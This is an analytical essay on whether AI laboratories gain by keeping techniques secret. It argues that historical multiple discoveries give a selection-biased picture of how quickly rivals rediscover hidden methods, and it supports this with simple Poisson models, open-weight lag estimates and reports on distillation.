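# Selection Bias from Unpublished Techniques: What Multiple Discoveries in AI Can Show About the Value of Secrecy

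## Multiple discovery, secrecy in AI laboratories and the inference that joins them

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people or groups independently find the same thing. Newton and Leibniz both arrived at the calculus, and science has many similar cases, including some in artificial intelligence (AI). Some people infer from the AI cases that secrecy gains a laboratory little, because a rival will soon find any technique it hides. But these cases are all ideas that were eventually published, disclosed or leaked, so they leave out any technique that a laboratory successfully hid. Statisticians call this selection bias, which arises when the chance of observing a case depends on the quantity they want to estimate. Here, outsiders are less likely to know of a technique the longer it stays secret. The missing cases need not all be lasting advantages, though, because several laboratories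 may hold the same hidden technique, each believing that it is alone (a silent multiple).

In this debate, a technique is a method or piece of know-how that improves how developers build, train or run AI systems. The term does not cover a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

### Multiples, singletons and rediscoveries

Most of the vocabulary comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. His *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) used "multiples" as shorthand for independent multiple discoveries. Multiples include nearly simultaneous discoveries and cases in which a scientist finds something that, unknown to him, somebody else had found years earlier. The opposite is a singleton, which Merton had defined in a 1961 paper as a discovery made only once in the history of science. Since nobody can inspect all of that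 history, a singleton is in practice a discovery with only one known finder.

A secret technique is rediscovered when a second group finds it without copying it from the first. The eighteenth-century natural philosopher Henry Cavendish is a useful precedent from outside industry. Many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton's work, takes this example from Merton's 1961 paper.

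Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data, is a multiple discovery close to AI. Theorists of machine learning care about it because it gives an exact meaning to the idea that a simple explanation is a short one. It is named after the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, but *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) points out that Ray Solomonoff, who was working in the US military research sector in the early 1960s, invented it before him.

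Merton gave a social explanation for such cases, in which a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. The 1961 paper went further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons, partly on the ground that news of a first discovery can stop others who were on their way to it. Merton called this hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". If every lone discovery counts as a multiple that was cut short, it is hard to say what evidence would refute the claim.

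### From multiples to the futility of secrecy

Applied to AI laboratories, the reasoning goes as follows.

1. Many important ideas in the visible record of AI, meaning the techniques that outsiders know of, had several independent finders, often within a short time.
2. A technique that a laboratory now withholds is an idea of the same kind, so other people will find it as well.
3. They will find it soon, so the laboratory's lead time (the period during which it has the technique and its rivals do not) will be short.
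4. A short lead time is worth little, so the laboratory gains little by withholding the technique.

Selection bias arises when the argument generalizes from ideas that became public to ideas that have not. The argument has two other gaps that would remain even if the public record were complete.

Even if others will find a technique, they may not find it soon. Kepler published a classification of the semiregular tilings of the plane (patterns that combine several kinds of regular polygon) in 1619. Whitty counts at least three rediscoveries, in 1887, 1905 and 1907, so the first came more than two and a half centuries later. Few people were looking at tilings, so Merton's condition about attention did not hold. The wait should be far shorter in AI, because large and well-funded teams are looking for better ways to train models all the time. How much shorter is an empirical matter and probably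 differs from one technique to the next. Whitty suggests that in mathematics a second finder becomes less likely when a result depends on "big machinery" that only a small and well-coordinated circle can use. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a technique whose benefit shows up only in the largest training runs, because very few organisations could stumble on it.

The remaining gap is between a short lead time and a worthless one.

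### What a secret is worth

The value of secrecy is what a laboratory gains by withholding a technique rather than publishing it. To a first approximation:

value of secrecy = lead time × advantage per month − costs of secrecy

A laboratory that keeps a technique secret has to guard it, works more slowly because colleagues cannot talk freely, and gives up whatever publication would have brought, such as prestige and recruits.

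Suppose that a laboratory spends $40 million a month on training and finds a technique that halves the computation needed to reach a given performance, a compute-efficiency gain of two. A rival without the technique must spend $80 million a month to keep up, so the advantage is worth $40 million a month. Suppose also that secrecy costs $100 million in total. If a rival rediscovers the technique after nine months, secrecy has still brought an advantage worth $360 million, at a cost of $100 million. The table compares this case with three others, one with a shorter lead and two with a much weaker technique that saves the laboratory only $2 million a month. All the figures are invented.

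| Advantage per month (millions of dollars) | Lead time (months) | Gain before costs | Costs of secrecy | Value of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 360 | 100 | 260 |
| 40 | 2 | 80 | 100 | −20 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 100 | −82 |
| 2 | 60 | 120 | 100 | 20 |

Rivals rediscover the technique in every row, yet secrecy makes money in two rows and loses money in the other two. Secrecy is profitable when the lead time exceeds the costs divided by the monthly advantage, a threshold of two and a half months for the strong technique and fifty months for the weak one. The fact that rivals eventually found an idea is therefore very weak evidence of whether hiding it was worthwhile. We also need to know when they found it and how much it helped.

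The formula is crude, and some corrections lower the result. Rivals need time to put a published paper to use. If they would have needed three months, secrecy added only six of the nine months, and the value in the first row falls from 260 million to 140 million. A laboratory may also keep paying for secrecy after a rival has secretly found the same thing, because it cannot know that its lead is over.

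Other corrections raise the estimated value of secrecy. If most of the drawbacks of secrecy build up month by month and stop when the lead does, a short lead makes the gain smaller but does not turn it into a loss. A head start can also outlast the secret. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They argue that anyone who had obtained this method before its publication would have had an advantage that compounded with every later generation of models. But they add that a stolen training recipe is useful only to an actor with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. A laboratory therefore gains nothing by hiding a technique from a rival who could not have used it.

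The RAND report cites an estimate that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory nine months ahead in *all* its techniques would need a little under half the computation its rivals need for the same performance. A single secret technique would normally account for only part of such a lead, but even a lead of a few months is worth taking seriously.

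### How AI laboratories came to publish less

For about a decade the question had little practical importance, because companies published much of what they found. Technology firms recruited university researchers by promising they could keep publishing (Albergotti, 2024, *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, Semafor). Google published its paper on the transformer, the network design underlying modern language models, during this period, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design.

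Developers of the large language models that followed OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 mostly kept their code, datasets and weights to themselves. Until about 2022, though, they still almost always described the architecture, the training process and the hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, chosen before training. These descriptions helped others. EleutherAI, an open research group, based the hyperparameters of its 20-billion-parameter model on those of GPT-3 because it could not afford to search for good values itself.

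Albergotti reported that by February 2024 leading AI companies were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers altogether. Google had shared little about the workings of its Gemini models, and OpenAI released very little about its most advanced work. Anthropic said that it would publish all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Meta was the exception. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) said in the article that the big companies still published plenty of research, but that it was less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked. A count of papers could therefore understate the secrecy.

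In April 2025 the Financial Times described new rules for publishing research at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Seven current and former scientists there told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers needed several approvals before publishing and that certain papers had to wait six months. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that the wait applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI, and that one researcher could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer papers today.

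The embargo keeps work secret only temporarily. This makes sense if DeepMind's managers think that a six-month lead is worth having and that withholding the work for longer would gain them less than the credit for publishing it. That is a guess about their reasoning, but it fits the formula better than it fits the view that withholding gains nothing.

Nothing since then suggests that the leading American companies have become more open. In December 2025, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented a study which found that the industry was withholding key information. In June 2026, Bratton (2026), in *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers*, described how the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski was trying to get academics to publish more open research because the frontier companies had decided to publish less. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind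 AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets. By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind its reasoning model R1, whereas OpenAI had withheld the method behind its earlier model, o1.

Most of this evidence is journalism, some of it based on anonymous staff, and it does not measure how much the companies hide. But it shows fairly clearly that they share less than they used to, which weakens the inference for a reason separate from the problem of missing cases. Merton's mechanism depends on a common stock of knowledge. Whitty observes that simultaneous discoveries in mathematics often follow an "unlocking idea". For example, Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made independent advances on the gaps between prime numbers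 in 2013, after a breakthrough by three other mathematicians in 2005. Had those three kept their result to themselves, Zhang and Maynard would have lacked that idea. AI multiples from the years of open publication likewise arose among people who were reading the same papers. Laboratories that share less have less knowledge in common, and may take longer to discover each other's secrets independently.

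### Deciding what to protect

A laboratory has to make this judgement whether or not it has good evidence. The RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, published in July 2026, sets out what it would take to protect techniques from increasingly capable thieves. It calls these techniques algorithmic insights and defines them as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that make an AI system substantially better in some respect, such as efficiency, capability or ease of deployment. The definition covers training, the refinement of a model after its main training, and the running of the finished model, and it includes both concepts and their practical implementations. It excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public.

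The report lists shelf life as one property of an insight, meaning how long it will remain "differentially valuable". Shelf life depends on whether something better will supersede the insight and on how long another party will take to discover it independently. The holder's advantage ends when either happens. If a technique would be obsolete after twelve months anyway, a rival who rediscovers it after nine shortens the advantage by only three months. A technique that nobody ever rediscovers may still be worthless within a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think shelf lives vary widely, from innovations that confer an advantage for a few weeks to others that might stay uniquely valuable for years.

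They leave each organisation to decide which insights deserve protection, and say it should weigh the potential for harmful capabilities, the likelihood of independent discovery, the competitive landscape and the overall pace and direction of AI development. They offer no method for estimating the likelihood of independent discovery. An organisation that wants a figure will naturally look to the history of AI ideas, and any bias in that history will carry over into its estimate.

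Misjudging how long a secret will last could do harm in either direction, because some security measures are much more burdensome than others. The lowest two of RAND's five security levels are close to ordinary good practice and impose little burden, so they could be worthwhile even if a secret lasted only weeks. The highest two require isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A laboratory that accepts all this to protect techniques its rivals will have within months seriously impedes its own research for no benefit, while one that declines because it assumes everything gets rediscovered may lose a lead of years.

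The same estimate matters to people who want less secrecy. *Plan A*, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China regulate frontier AI jointly and let each other see all AI research. Under the plan, as Cotra (2026) describes it in *Total research transparency would be nice*, everyone could see anything that one AI researcher can see, including training code and architecture designs. Laboratories would give up little under such an agreement if rivals soon rediscover most secrets. But if the best secrets last for years, the agreement would take away one of the most valuable things a leading laboratory owns, and negotiators could expect much more resistance.

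## The view that AI secrets are soon rediscovered and secrecy gains little

Many people who follow the AI industry expect a laboratory's secrets to last for months rather than years. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a repeating cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance, then the others work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap. They write that "nothing stays secret forever" and that the only question is how long it takes. They measured this with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found that the time needed to catch up with closed models has roughly halved with each generation. Open-weight developers took eight and a half months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024, and just under five months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5,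 which many experts regard as the first reliable agent.

### Discoveries whose time has come

This view is based on Merton's theory that discoveries are virtually inevitable in the right conditions. Merton had only 264 cases of multiple discovery, and the largest later collection, which took a decade of searching by hand, had 1,434. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched citation records by computer instead.

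They looked for papers that had displaced an older paper on the same problem, much as light bulbs displaced candles. Their measure is the disruption index, D, which sorts later papers by what they cite:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite both, and Nₖ is the number that cite only the references. Suppose 80 later papers cite a paper alone, 20 cite it together with its references, and 100 cite only the references. Then D is (80 − 20)/200, or 0.3. A high value means that later researchers stopped citing the older work. Li and colleagues show that D depends mainly on how a paper competes with its single most-cited reference. They also found that the two usually deal with the same subject. Among the top 2% of papers by D, drawn from more than 40 million articles, 62% shared a field with their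 most-cited reference, against 1.5% expected by chance.

Li and colleagues treat several disruptive papers as a multiple discovery when they share the same most-cited reference. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for example, each reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the 1930s, Turing with an imaginary machine and Church with a formal calculus. The sample was 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020, each with at least 100 citations and a disruption score (D) above 0.2.

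If every discovery had the same chance of turning up in many independent searches, the number of finders would follow a Poisson distribution, as Merton's model assumed. Counts would then cluster around the average, so if the average were two finders per discovery, only about one discovery in 20,000 would have ten or more. Li and colleagues found instead that most multiples are small and a few are very large. Merton's cases showed the same pattern, as did the later hand-made collection and 880 multiples from a database of protein structures. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs typically come in multiples and are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, even though Merton's mathematics was wrong.

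The long tail makes the average a poor guide to any particular technique. Some ideas have many discoverers and others hardly any, and a laboratory with a secret does not know which kind it has.

Even if Li and colleagues are right that somebody else would eventually have made most breakthroughs, a laboratory cannot infer from this how long it would have a technique to itself. They acknowledge that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how and when breakthroughs happen. Their method is also open to some doubt, because two papers can displace the same predecessor in citations without containing the same discovery, and the researchers may not have worked independently. Li and colleagues present Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as an independent counterpart to James Watson and Francis Crick's, but Watson and Crick had seen unpublished X-ray results from Franklin's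 laboratory before they finished their model. Citation data cannot distinguish rediscovery from a leak, and the evidence about AI companies has the same weakness.

### Open-weight models close behind

Buck and Anders make the most direct argument about AI in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Buck, who drafted it, asks how far into the future an outsider would have to see to be as well informed as an employee of a leading AI company. Buck guesses two and a half months, which is close to the median view of the company staff Buck asked.

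This figure does not estimate what a rival would gain, because it covers only information that helps make AI safe, and Buck is an unusually well-connected outsider who hears rumours and occasional leaks. The reasoning behind it is more relevant. Buck thinks AI companies have little "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones even though their developers have less computing power and worse data.

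A model's performance depends on computation, data and technique. If open-weight developers have less computation and data than closed companies but their models perform nearly as well, their techniques can hardly be much worse. Since open-weight developers disclose much of what they do, whatever techniques the closed companies keep secret cannot be adding very much.

Chinese developers do face a shortage of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It also estimates, speculatively, that OpenAI's o1 took about ten times as much computation to train as DeepSeek's R1.

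The gap in performance is much smaller. In May 2026 Epoch AI put it at an average of four months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. When they required the open-weight model to score higher than the closed one, the average rose to six months. They had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

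*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) made a similar comparison on a different index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Other flagship releases were further behind at launch, including R1 at 130 days and Amazon's Ergo at 175.

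These figures probably understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The most likely reason is that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to the public tests. The lag is also larger for some skills than for others. Epoch AI's summary page, *Open-weight models*, lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity.

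All these comparisons measure the gap from a closed model's release, although its developer may have had the underlying techniques long before. GPT-4, for instance, finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Open-weight developers also take time to release their models after training, so only the difference between the two delays would add to the gap.

A reasonable reading is that the best open-weight models are three to ten months behind, depending on the test. If rediscovery alone had kept the gap that small, the argument would show only that closed companies cannot hold a large overall advantage in technique for long, not that secrecy gains them little. In the earlier invented example, keeping the strong technique secret broke even after two and a half months, so a four-month lead would still be worth having. An overall gap can also hide a long-lived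 secret if open-weight developers make up for one missing technique with others of their own.

### Copying instead of rediscovering

The main difficulty with the open-weight argument is that rivals can keep up by copying. One way is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The method is common and legitimate when companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. But in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

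The accusations grew in September, when the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese developers in a warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of those developers' strategy and said that it significantly shortened their development times. Ten days later, Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported that leading American companies were also warning the authorities. In September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

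The accusers have a commercial or national interest, and China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not quantify how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI overall. But several of the accused companies make models that keep the measured gap small, including Kimi and R1.

Epoch AI guesses, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can cut the computation a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. If R1 needed a tenth of o1's computation, as estimated, and distillation accounted for a fourfold saving, DeepSeek's other methods would have had to supply a further 2.5-fold saving. On these rough numbers, copying outputs explains a large part of how developers with less computing power keep up, and their own skill or borrowed ideas explain the rest.

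Buck and Anders concede in a footnote that the capability gap understates how far open-weight developers' algorithms lag. Distillation passes on a model's capabilities without revealing how its makers trained it. An open-weight developer could therefore come within four months of a closed model's capabilities and still lack the techniques used to build it.

Techniques can also spread when researchers change jobs or gossip. Epoch AI cites moves from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but notes that people and ideas flow in both directions and doubts that this could offset a tenfold shortage of computing power. In *Things that confuse me about the current AI market*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, somebody asked whether an exodus of staff had spread secret ideas across the industry. The reply was that there was little secret knowledge to spread, and that the real hurdle was the several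 months needed to assemble money, data and computers. Neither side offered data on what departing employees took with them.

Rivals also learn from a model's release that its capabilities are achievable. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories produced reasoning models within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. These cases are closer to rediscovery than distillation is, because the followers had to work out much of the method themselves. But they already knew the result was possible, so their speed is a poor guide to how long a technique would stay secret if nobody outside the laboratory knew that it worked.

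The timing is another reason to suspect that followers had help or were already close. Epoch AI supposes, for illustration, that a developer needs three months for a new training run even if it knows at once how to reproduce a rival's innovation. If the gap is four months, the follower would have only one month to work out the innovation. A gap of this size is compatible with either of two explanations. Some followers may well have found the relevant techniques before the leader's release, which would support the view that secrets are soon rediscovered. Others may have needed less time because they could train on the leader's outputs.

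It matters which explanation is right because a laboratory can do something about copying. It can vet its staff, limit who sees a technique, block suspicious accounts or keep its best model for internal use, but none of this would stop a rival from finding the same technique independently. Heavy security is therefore largely wasted if rediscovery keeps the gap small, but could lengthen a laboratory's lead if copying does. Until a laboratory stops the copying, however, both explanations support the conclusion that hiding a technique gains it less than it might hope. A rival that can distil the finished model gets much of the benefit without learning the secret.

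Anthropic's new safeguards against distillation may soon provide a partial test of how much copying has mattered. EconoTimes reports that, according to early results Anthropic published in October 2026, the safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to harvest. If they hold and other American companies adopt similar ones, a widening gap over the next year would suggest that copying had been important. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of only 64 days in November is not yet strong evidence either way, since Moonshot could have gathered training data before the safeguards took effect.

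### No known lead from a secret algorithm

Some people who doubt the value of secrecy also appeal to history. They say they cannot think of any laboratory whose lead depended on an algorithm that no one else knew. In their view, the leading laboratories got ahead by making published methods work unusually well.

If this is true of every past leader, then laboratories have rarely gotten ahead by hiding the central idea of a new method. But practical knowledge of how to make a method work could still be a valuable secret. A published algorithm may work well only for the dozen or so people who know the right settings and adjustments. That know-how is also a technique, and it may be harder to rediscover than a clever idea because finding it can take many expensive experiments.

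OpenAI's reasoning models are the most obvious challenge to the historical claim. Buck and Anders list the method behind these models among a few secrets that did matter. It uses reinforcement learning to improve the chain of written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. By their dating, the secret lasted about ten months, from November 2023 at the latest until the release of o1 in September 2024. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed that the other companies already knew of the method. A defender of the argument can reply that reinforcement learning and chains of reasoning were both public ideas, so the algorithm was not wholly secret. That reply defends only a much weaker claim, since almost every new method combines older ones.

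Another of their examples, the Chinchilla scaling laws, supports the view that secrecy gains little. These laws describe how best to divide computation between a larger model and more training data. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew them before DeepMind published them, so at least three companies had the same valuable knowledge, and none could have gained much over the others by hiding it.

Both examples are known only because someone eventually talked or published. Nobody can name a lead built on a wholly secret algorithm, but this is good evidence that such leads don't exist only if outsiders would probably have heard of one.

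## The view that successful secrets are missing from the record

Outsiders may not have heard of such a lead even if one exists. A laboratory that owes its lead to a secret technique has every reason to keep quiet, and the people likeliest to reveal the technique are rivals who have found it too. The selection argument extends this point to the whole record of AI ideas:

1. Outsiders learn of a secret technique only if somebody publishes, discloses or leaks it.
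2. The laboratory that holds the secret stays silent, so the news usually comes from a rival who has found the technique independently.
3. The more rivals find a technique, the likelier it is that at least one of them publishes it.
4. The visible record therefore contains a disproportionate number of techniques that are easy to rediscover, and few or none that only one laboratory ever found.
5. So the rediscovery rate (the share of techniques that at least one rival finds) is higher among visible techniques than among all the techniques that laboratories have tried to keep secret.

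Buck and Anders's examples of important secrets show how this happens. They mention the Chinchilla scaling laws, the method behind o1, and a negative result. OpenAI's staff apparently knew well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains in capability. Buck remarks that all three are now fairly visible to the public. This must be true of any secret that an outsider can list. Buck also thinks the leading companies shared little non-public knowledge, but sensibly adds "as far as we know".

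The weakest step is the assumption that the holder stays silent. OpenAI itself announced o1, DeepMind's embargo on strategic papers lasts only six months, and employees talk. But laboratories do not choose at random what to disclose, so the disclosed cases may not be a fair sample of the rest. A laboratory has a reason to publish first and take the credit if it thinks its rivals are close, and to wait if it thinks it is alone. If managers are even moderately good at judging how close their rivals are, their voluntary disclosures will also favour techniques that are easy to rediscover.

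### A model of what outsiders see

A simple model shows roughly how large the bias could be. A laboratory has a technique that it never discloses. The number of rivals who find the technique within a set period follows a Poisson distribution, as in Merton's model, with mean m. Each rival who finds it publishes it with probability p and otherwise keeps it secret.

The probability that no rival finds the technique is e^(−m). The number of rivals who both find and publish it also follows a Poisson distribution, with the smaller mean mp, so the probability that nobody publishes is e^(−mp). Therefore:

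probability of rediscovery = 1 − e^(−m)

probability of becoming visible = 1 − e^(−mp)

A technique becomes visible only when a rival publishes it, so rivals have rediscovered every visible technique, whatever the values of m and p.

Suppose laboratories hold 100 secrets. Fifty are easy ideas with m = 2, and fifty are hard ideas with m = 0.1. Rivals publish half of what they find, so p = 0.5. The table shows the expected results, rounded to whole numbers.

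| | Easy ideas | Hard ideas | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets held | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Rediscovered by a rival | 43 | 5 | 48 |
| Visible to outsiders | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Still hidden | 18 | 48 | 66 |

An observer who studies the 34 visible techniques sees a rediscovery rate of 100%, but the true rate is 48%. Easy ideas make up about 93% of the visible techniques but only half of the whole set. The visible techniques average about 2.5 rival finders each, compared with about one for the whole set.

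The observer would also misjudge the speed of rediscovery. Suppose the set period is two years and rivals are equally likely to find a technique at any time. A rival would take forty years, on average, to publish a given hard idea. But the few hard ideas that do appear within the two years take only twelve months on average, and the easy ones take ten. The two averages are so close because the observer cannot yet have seen a wait longer than two years. The AI record has a similar limit. Companies have kept most of their methods secret only since about 2022, so there cannot yet be an example of a secret that took rivals ten years to find.

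Laboratories publish less than they used to, which corresponds to a lower probability p that a rival publishes. The next table uses the same 100 secrets and changes only p.

| Probability that a finder publishes (p) | Visible | Hidden | Easy ideas among the visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 52 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 34 | 66 | 93% |
| 0.2 | 17 | 83 | 94% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 95 | 95% |

When rivals publish less, the record becomes much smaller, but its composition hardly changes. Even if rivals published everything they found, the observer would still see a rediscovery rate of 100%, and nine in ten visible ideas would be easy. The bias therefore comes mainly from the original holder not publishing. When rivals don't publish either, outsiders have fewer cases to learn from, and more of the hidden techniques are silent multiples.

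Rivals probably publish a smaller share of their hard ideas than of their easy ones, because the few companies that could find a method suited only to the largest training runs are among the most secretive. If rivals publish half of the easy ideas they find but only a tenth of the hard ones, easy ideas make up more than 98% of the visible record.

All these values are invented, but m = 0.1 is not an extreme choice for a hard idea. It means about a 10% chance that at least one rival finds the idea within the period. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several estimates of how often multiples occur. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), Clancy tentatively put the rate of simultaneous discovery in science at 2–3%, and the chance that someone will reinvent a given invention within the next decade at perhaps 8%. In the model, an 8% chance corresponds to an m of about 0.08 over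 ten years.

AI techniques should usually have a higher m than that because so many teams are looking for them. Publication also lowers the measured rates by ending other people's searches. Even so, the estimates are a useful corrective to the famous lists of multiples, such as the roughly 150 cases that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected in 1922. A long list proves that multiples are not extremely rare, but it can't give their rate because it leaves out discoveries that had only one finder.

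### Techniques that leave no outward sign

In the model, outsiders learn of a technique only from a rival, but in practice they can sometimes work it out from the product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define observability as how far outsiders can detect or infer an insight from a system's behaviour or other external signals. Their least observable example is "a subtle training trick that leaves no obvious signature", and their most observable is the concept of reasoning models, which outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. A new architecture falls in between, since outsiders might infer part of it from benchmark results or the system's outputs and response times.

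Observability makes a large difference to what enters the record. Let o be the probability that the product gives the technique away. Then:

probability of becoming visible = 1 − (1 − o) × e^(−mp)

With m = 0.1 and p = 0.5, a hard idea that leaves no outward sign has a 5% chance of becoming visible. An equally hard idea with o = 0.8 has an 81% chance, so outsiders are about 16 times as likely to hear of it. Rivals will also tend to catch up with the observable idea sooner, as they did after OpenAI released o1.

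The visible record of AI therefore probably overrepresents new kinds of model and underrepresents improvements to the training process. Users could tell that o1 reasoned at length before answering. But if a company finds a way to train a model with 20% less computation, the model may behave exactly as it would have otherwise, and the saving will appear only in the company's accounts.

Several of the secrets Buck and Anders mention are of this less observable kind. Even open-weight developers keep their data mixes private, that is, the proportions in which they combine sources of training data. Outsiders know that the leading companies use character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, but very little about how. Negative results may be the hardest to observe, because outsiders can't tell from a product which experiments its makers decided not to run. Yet knowing that an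 expensive line of research will fail can save a laboratory a lot of money.

Whether a technique leaks also depends on its size and on how many people know it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a small tuning trick can be explained in a few sentences, whereas a custom training pipeline may need tens of thousands of lines of code. Some techniques stay within a small research team, but many are useful only if the company shares them widely with its engineers. People with access to a model's weights can also learn some of the innovations behind it, so a closed model protects those innovations better than an open-weight one.

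The secrets most likely to last are therefore those that take a lot of information to convey, are known to few people, and have no recognisable effect on the product. These are not necessarily the most valuable secrets, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the transformer's attention mechanism, which was transformative but simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

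### Why the missing cases do not prove that secrets last

The selection argument shows that the visible record is weak evidence about how often rivals rediscover secrets, but not that many durable secrets exist. If laboratories held 54 easy secrets and no hard ones, about 34 would still become visible with p = 0.5, as in the original example. Rivals would then have rediscovered 86% of the secrets, and people who expect early rediscovery would be nearly right.

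If the same Poisson distribution applied to every idea, a statistician could tell these two situations apart by counting how many rivals published each visible technique. The statistician could estimate the distribution's mean from the numbers of techniques with one, two or three publishers, then use it to estimate how many techniques nobody published.

In *Abstracts 1-199*, Simonton describes a 1978 study that applied a Poisson model to the multiple discoveries collected by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. The model predicted almost all the variation in how many finders each one had. Simonton concluded that historians may have greatly undercounted multiples, especially those with few finders, and that a large proportion of possible discoveries fail altogether. In that study, a discovery with no finders was an idea that nobody had, whereas a secret with no rival finders is missing from the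 record even though one laboratory is using it.

The correction fails if some ideas are much harder to find than others, and the long tail that Li and colleagues found suggests some are. In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard secrets, about 21 of the 34 visible techniques would have exactly one publisher, compared with about 20 if there were 54 easy secrets and no hard ones. A difference of one technique is too small for anyone to infer that 48 hard secrets are missing.

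The model also helps assess the claim that nobody can name a lead built on a wholly secret algorithm. Suppose that laboratories hold either ten such algorithms or none, and that each has a 5% chance of becoming visible, as hard ideas do in the model. If there are ten, the probability that outsiders have heard of none is still 61%. Somebody who began with even odds should then be only 62% confident that there are none. If each algorithm instead had an 80% chance of becoming visible, hearing of none would be almost conclusive evidence that none exist. The historical argument is therefore fairly strong for the central idea behind a new kind of product, but very weak for tricks that affect only the cost of training.

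### Claims that hidden techniques are worth a great deal

People who believe that AI companies have valuable secrets need other grounds, and some rely on inside knowledge of the industry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a particularly strong claim in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 series of essays on the race to build artificial general intelligence. One of the essays, *Lock Down the Labs*, argues that American laboratories' secrets could be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times more computing power. Aschenbrenner thought people underrated these secrets because companies had published everything until a couple of years earlier. Now that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing, Aschenbrenner expected a few of them to pull far ahead of open-source developers and other countries.

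This is a version of the selection argument, but its figures depend largely on the assumption that rivals would not find the techniques for years, which is the point in dispute. Aschenbrenner started from a trend in which better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 3.2, or half an order of magnitude, each year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes two years to build and a hundredfold one takes four. Aschenbrenner expected further gains on top of the trend, which would shorten these times.

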